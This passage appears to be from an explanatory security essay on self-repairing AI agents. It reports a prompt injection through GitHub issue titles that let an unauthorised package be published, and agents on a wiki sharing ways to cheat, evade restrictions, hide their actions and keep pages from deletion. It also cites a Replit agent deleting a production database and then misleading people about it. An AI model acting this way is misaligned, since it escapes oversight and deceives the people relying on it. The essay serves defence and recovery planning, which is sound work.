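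### How one AI tool came to install another

The best-documented case outside the laboratory involved Cline, an AI coding assistant, and reached users through its software updates. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the company had set up Claude to sort the issues that people filed on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file one, and Claude could run commands while it read them. Events then unfolded as follows:

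1. On January 1, 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan privately reported the weakness to Cline, which didn't act on the report.
2. On January 28, an attacker filed an issue whose title contained a hidden instruction to install a package, as the security firm Grith described in an account quoted by Krebs on Security (2026).
3. On February 9, Khan made the weakness public. Cline removed the sorting system within 30 minutes, but it deleted the wrong publishing token and left the exposed one active.
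4. On February 17, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. Cline replaced it about eight hours later.

The sorting system had no permission to publish software and never exchanged messages with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. But the two shared a cache, a store of temporary files. Someone who controlled Claude could plant files in the cache for the release job to run, and that job had access to the publishing tokens.

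Krebs on Security reports that thousands of systems received OpenClaw, with full system access, without their owners' consent. Cline considers the harm low because OpenClaw is legitimate software, the rest of the package was unchanged and no user data was taken. Cline describes what happened fairly but understates the danger. Whoever had the token could have published something malicious, and owners are unlikely to carefully configure or monitor an agent they don't know about.

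The incident shows that prompt injection against one AI tool can open a route to machines that run another. It doesn't meet the definition of spread, because there is no evidence that an attacker controlled the newly installed OpenClaw agents or that they passed anything on. The package's installation script installed OpenClaw, so no model on those machines had to follow injected instructions.

### Laboratory evidence and reports from the field

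A later incident involved many agents but apparently no attacker. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters investigation, describes more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. OpenAI's agents had used it as a message board, where they exchanged ways to cheat on tasks, get around restrictions and hide what they had done. When an administrator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, agents made backups, including one named to start with "ZZZ" so that it would be deleted last.

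This is strong evidence that agents in the field can share unsafe methods through a public file. The number of edits doesn't show whether reading the wiki changed what other agents did. A supervisor that checked only direct messages between its agents would have missed the exchange.

In controlled tests, OpenAI's internal attack-testing system found prompts that agents copied into their own emails and files, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models to resist such copying. *Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Claude agents in controlled tests at Anthropic sabotaged rivals and even used self-replicating malware.

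The phrase "AI worm" can also mean malware that uses a model to decide how to break into the next device, as in the research Page (2026) describes in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*. That kind of worm doesn't need an agent on the target device, unlike the prompts in Lee and Tiwari's and Microsoft's tests, which spread by getting agents to follow them.

Field evidence is stronger for attacks on single agents and their tools than for compromises that spread between agents. Microsoft (2026) counts 99 security flaws published in 2025 for software related to MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and describes poisoned tools as a current threat. Such flaws give attackers a way into the first agent. The evidence that a compromise can then spread to other agents on its own comes almost entirely from lab experiments and simulations.

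The lack of confirmed field cases is only weak evidence that such spread is rare, because it can be hard to detect. Charlie rewrote the attacker's request in its own words, so Bob's messages contained no trace of the attacker. An operator who looked only at Bob's log would have seen a friendly question from another agent.

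## Arranging maintenance so that a compromise can be contained and removed

Suppose agents A and B repair each other every night, and the same hostile instruction has reached both. On Monday the operator removes it from A, but that night B repairs A and puts the instruction back. On Tuesday the operator removes it from B, and that night A repairs B and puts it back. By Wednesday both agents have the instruction again.

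B can put the instruction back into A without being hijacked itself. If B repairs A from last week's copy of A's files, and that copy contains the instruction, B will treat the operator's cleaning as damage and restore the missing line. The newly cleaned A might fix B before this happens, but only if A's repair job runs first and A recognises the fault in B.

### Robin Hood and Friar Tuck

*A Classic Tale* (Bennett, 1995) retells a programmers' story about the same problem, involving two programs from the mid-1970s. Support staff at Motorola had found a way around the security of Xerox's CP-V operating system and reported it. Xerox did nothing for months, so the staff wrote the two programs, Robin Hood and Friar Tuck, to demonstrate the hole.

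Both programs ran in the background, and each monitored the other. When the operator killed one, the other started a new copy within milliseconds. Killing both at the same moment was very difficult, so Xerox's programmers crashed the whole system instead. The programs came back when the system restarted, because they had added themselves to the stored image the computer started from. The staff finally removed them by starting from a clean tape and reinstalling the core of the operating system.

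The story reached Bennett's humour mailing list through several people, about twenty years after the events, so some details may have been embellished. But the mechanism is ordinary, and it shows both parts of the operator's problem. Stopping the two programs together kept them from rescuing each other, but they survived in the copy used for the restart.

### When cleaning one agent at a time works

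An operator can check a group of agents for this problem in advance by drawing an arrow from X to Y wherever X can change what Y does, whether by editing Y's files, sending it messages or writing something that Y reads. If the arrows form no loop, the operator can start with an agent that no arrow points to, then clean each of the others once all the agents with arrows pointing to it are clean. If the arrows do form a loop, no agent in it is safe to clean first, because another agent in the loop that hasn't been cleaned can still change what it does.

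If a one-way supervisor reads its worker's raw logs, the worker can influence it through them, which creates a loop. Replacing the logs with fixed status codes removes most of that influence. A shared memory store lets every agent that can write to it influence every agent that reads it.

### The order of recovery

For agents in a loop, the safest order is:

1. Stop all the linked agents together.
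2. Revoke their credentials.
3. Restore each agent from a copy that no agent could write.
4. Check the stores they share.
5. Reconnect one link at a time.

The first step has to include whatever would restart the agents. In claw-log's guide, for example, the operating system restarts the watcher after ten seconds. Disconnecting the machines from the network is crude, but it quickly cuts off an outside attacker. Before deleting anything, the operator should copy the agents' files and logs to somewhere the agents can't reach. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends quarantine and a record of what came from what before any deletion, because a repair can erase evidence of how the incident happened. The operator will need that evidence to choose a backup.

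The next step is to revoke the agents' credentials, because a stolen key still works while the agents are off. Velida's *Preventing Rogue AI Agents* describes a kill switch for Biotrackr, a health-data assistant. The assistant has its own identity, separate from the rest of the application, so disabling that identity cuts off its access to data and leaves everything else running. This works well for an agent whose tools only read data, but it would not be enough for a repair agent with a command line, which can keep editing local files without a token.

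Backups are another reason to revoke keys first, since they may contain old ones. *Always-On Agents* describes attacks in which restoring an agent brings back authority that was supposed to have lapsed. If the operator has already revoked the keys with the services that issued them, the restored copies are useless. The operator should install new keys only after the restore, or a compromised agent could read them.

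### Choosing a copy to restore

In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested backups on a lightweight imitation of OpenClaw. They kept some backups under the agent's own user account and others under a separate protected account. They then corrupted the agent's files and, in some runs, also destroyed every backup the agent could reach. Only the protected backups survived those runs, and they restored the files after every corruption tested.

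The experiment assumed that the attacker could not control the operating system or the backup software. That assumption fails for an agent with administrator rights, so its backups belong on another machine. That machine should fetch the files itself, so the agent never holds a credential for the backup store.

A clean copy is still needed when the container is replaced, because files can persist from one container to the next. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* reports that this happened in one of two commercial agent systems that IBM researchers attacked in 2025.

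Chen and colleagues already knew which backup was clean, and an operator usually won't. A recent backup may contain the compromise, while an older one discards good work. If the compromise began at time s, the operator stopped the agents at time d, and backups run at intervals of T, then:

d − s ≤ work lost ≤ (d − s) + T

Suppose a compromise begins on March 1, the operator stops the agents on March 13, and backups run daily. Restoring the last clean backup loses 12 to 13 days of work, and an operator who keeps backups for only a week has no clean one left. Hourly backups would save less than a day of work. Earlier detection would save more, but it is difficult because the detectors that Chen and colleagues tested either flagged a substantial part of the agents' legitimate activity or caught only some of the attacks. If the agents are linked, it is safest to assume that the compromise began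 on the earliest date any of them could have been compromised.

The alternative is to remove only the bad entries. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested this on 24 combinations of memory system, agent framework and model. The agents removed the planted memory and kept the good memory in 56.1% of cases. Damage to good memory caused more of the failures than leftover planted memory did. Selective removal might therefore suit an agent with valuable memory if the operator keeps an untouched copy and compares the cleaned memory with it.

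### Shared stores and outside effects

A restored agent that reads a poisoned shared folder can be compromised again within minutes, so the fourth step has to come before any agent reconnects. The check should cover shared memory, linked documents, caches, and summaries made from any of these. *Always-On Agents* found no method for rolling back memory distributed across several agents, and no model of how revoking one memory entry should affect others derived from it.

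*PropGuard* (2026) offers a partial solution for agents working on one task. It traces harmful output to the agent where it entered, has a model clean that agent's state and write a new response, then reruns the later agents from that point. Rerunning them is useful because it replaces everything built on the bad response. But the cleaning model reads the compromised agent's memory and tool outputs, so it is exposed to the same hostile text as any other repairer.

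Replay and restoration also can't undo what has already happened outside the system. An agent restored to last week's memory may pay an invoice a second time because its record of the first payment is gone. As remedies, *Always-On Agents* describes recording irreversible actions separately and giving each workflow step a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. An operator should therefore check sent emails, payments and published files against the services' own records before turning the agents back on.

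### Reconnecting one link at a time

Restoring links one at a time helps the operator trace a fault that returns, because the newest link is the likely carrier. If the operator restores them all at once, nobody can tell which link carried the fault. In a pair of agents that repair each other, the operator could let A repair B for several nights before allowing B to repair A.

Velida suggests bringing an agent back with a few tools and adding more as it continues to behave normally. Velida also suggests challenge tasks, which are test requests with known correct responses. Passing them is only modest evidence that an agent is clean, because a planted memory can have no effect until a particular request activates it.

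### Four arrangements compared

The table assumes that supervisors and repairers have broad write access.

| Arrangement | Failures it repairs | What one compromised member can reach | What the operator must do to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog and one agent | Crashes and hangs | Only itself, unless it can edit the watchdog's script | Turn off the watchdog, restore the agent, turn the watchdog back on |
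| One-way supervisor | Crashes, hangs and many unforeseen faults in the worker, but none in the supervisor | A supervisor can reach the worker. A worker can reach a supervisor that reads its logs or messages | Stop and restore both, then give the supervisor back its access |
| Mutual pair | The same faults in either agent, while the other works | The other agent, directly | Stop both together, restore both, then reconnect one direction at a time |
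| Ring of three (A repairs B, B repairs C, C repairs A) | The same faults in any agent, or in two at once if the third still works | One neighbour directly, and the third agent through it | Stop all three together, restore all three, then test two links before closing the ring |

The ring survives breakdowns better than the other three arrangements. If A and B both fail, C can repair A, which can then repair B. A compromise of C can spread to both of them along the same path. With one repair each night, a compromise spreading through repairs takes two nights to reach every agent, compared with one in a pair. That gives the operator an extra day to notice, but the third agent also gives attackers another way in. If the agents read each other's logs, a compromised agent can reach both neighbours directly, and the operator loses the extra day.

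*LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which hierarchical groups of agents recovered best from faulty members. This gives some support for a one-way supervisor, but a group that recovers from a faulty member may not recover from a hijacked leader.

For most operators, the best choice is probably a one-way supervisor with narrow repair rights, plus a plain watchdog that restarts the supervisor if it crashes. If the supervisor's configuration breaks, the operator still has to fix it. That should happen less often than with a worker, since a supervisor with one job has fewer settings and reads less outside text.

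Operators who still want mutual repair can at least limit how often it runs. *OWASP ASI08*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists feedback loops in automatic repair as one way failures spread between agents. It recommends circuit breakers, which stop automation when something keeps going wrong. In the Monday and Tuesday example, a fixed program could count repairs to each file and alert the operator when the same line came back a second time.

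### Using different models

Running the two agents on different models reduces the chance that one text hijacks both. In a mutual pair, however, it can make a compromise more likely. Suppose an attacker can show the same text to both agents, and each has a 10% chance of obeying it:

| | At least one agent obeys | Both agents obey |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, identical reactions | 10% | 10% |
| Different models, independent reactions | 19% | 1% |

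If each agent can rewrite the other, the attacker needs only one of them, so the first column applies and the different models do worse. Different models help when the attacker must fool both, for example when one agent proposes a repair and the other must approve it. They also help when a supervisor reads the logs of a hijacked worker. Real models fall between the two rows because their errors are correlated.

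Some attacks, such as a command hidden in a skill's script, barely depend on the model's judgement. Two agents on different models may also share software. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a backdoor in LiteLLM, a component that connects many agent frameworks to language models. The compromised version was available for three hours in March 2026 and had nearly 47,000 downloads. Two agents on different vendors' models could both have installed it. Using different models also doesn't prevent the re-infection loop if one agent restores its partner from a bad backup.

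### The price of approval and separation

One objection to these precautions is that they lose the time automatic maintenance was meant to save. If a person has to approve every repair, an agent that fails at three in the morning stays down until someone wakes up.

Approval also protects less than it appears to. One product in the IBM tests was an assistant that investigated bug reports on GitHub when a developer tagged them. Its makers considered anyone who applied the tag to be "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The testers hid instructions in a link with no visible text, so the developer saw a harmless report, but the assistant read the raw version and followed the instructions.

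Operators can require approval only for changes that a model has written, and let restarts and fixed restores run without it. Most failures would then probably need no approval. The approval screen should show the exact change to the file, because a summary by the repairing model could leave out the harmful part.

Separation has a similar drawback, because the supervisor can't repair an unforeseen fault until someone grants it more access. For a personal assistant, an extra hour offline is usually much less of a problem than rebuilding two agents and losing 12 days of memory. A business that can't tolerate an extra hour offline may do better to pay someone to be on call than to give its agents wider access.

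### Logs that agents cannot change

An operator can trace a bad repair only if the record of what the agent did survives the repair. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* found that commercial products did not always log an agent's reasoning, actions and observations, which made it harder to establish why the agent had misbehaved. It also found that existing monitoring missed malicious activity because the activity came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

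On a default OpenClaw installation, a hijacked agent could presumably also alter any log stored under the user's account. Velida found a milder form of this weakness in Biotrackr, where administrators could edit the logs, and recommends storage that allows new entries but no changes to old ones.

Such storage preserves false entries along with true ones. Ordinary software should therefore record each repair, including which agent made it, which credential the agent used, what it had read, and what the file contained before and after. The agent's own explanation can be stored alongside as a claim to check. Chen and colleagues show that the operating system can capture much of this, since it can link a change to the process that made it. But it can't determine whether the change was legitimate, because a hijacked agent and a healthy one may write to the same file in the same way.

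### OWASP's guidance and the evidence behind it

OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a list of ten risks for AI agents after review by more than 100 experts. Several apply directly to maintenance, including abuse of identity and privilege, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents.

The launch post for *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists a real incident or exploit for six of the ten risks. It lists none for insecure messages or cascading failures, the two risks closest to a compromise that spreads between agents.

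For rogue agents, OWASP recommends tamper-proof logs, isolation, kill switches, revoked credentials, quarantine, and human approval before an agent returns to service. These measures cover most of the steps in the recovery order above, although the guidelines that Velida quotes don't specify an order for agents that repair each other. OWASP also recommends "watchdog agents" to check their peers' behaviour. Watchdogs that use language models can be hijacked by the output they check, unlike the fixed watchdogs in the table of arrangements.

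The evidence for the main pieces of advice is uneven:

| Advice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Keep backups out of the agent's reach | Tested. Protected backups survived and restored every corruption tried |
| Sandbox the agent's tools | Tested. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped AgentWorm completely |
| Check actions outside the model | Tested on small, artificial sets of tasks, where it stopped every unsafe action |
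| Remove only the poisoned memory | Tested. It worked in 56.1% of cases |
| Rely on a user's approval | Tested. Hidden text defeated it |
| Use a kill switch | Velida built one, but reports no trial against a hijacked agent |
| Require challenge tasks and human approval before an agent returns | Recommended only |
| Stop linked agents together and reconnect them one at a time | Follows from the re-infection loop, with the Xerox story as a precedent |

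Recovery is the least studied part. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* reviewed, 27 dealt with rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded, how much was lost or what resources it required. Chen and colleagues have since begun to measure these things, but only for a single agent with a backup known to be clean.

### Who answers for a bad repair

The operator is responsible for harm done by a repair agent, because the operator gave that agent the power to change another and could have withheld it. An agent can't compensate anyone, so blaming it doesn't help a person whose files it deleted. Developers remain responsible for defects in the software they supply. How the law divides the cost will depend on the contract and the country.

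AI developers sometimes try to pass more of this responsibility to users. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* contrasts cloud companies, which publish how they share security duties with customers, with AI developers who leave security to vague prompts or to users who can't assess the risks. The GitHub assistant's tag is a good example, because it is unreasonable to hold a developer using the assistant to consent that covered instructions nobody could see on the page.

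An agent's own account can't settle who was at fault. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes a coding agent at the software company Replit that invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. An organisation with several operators should therefore make one named person responsible for each link through which one agent can repair another, and record who granted the access. Investigators who find a damaged file can then use the log to find someone who can explain the decision.

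People affected by a repair also need a way to challenge it. If an operator restores an agent to its March 1 state, the agent may lose instructions that a colleague gave it on March 5. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* argues that a rollback remains internal maintenance unless people outside can contest whether it worked. At a minimum, the operator should tell that colleague which days were lost and keep the quarantined copy long enough to recover the instructions by hand.
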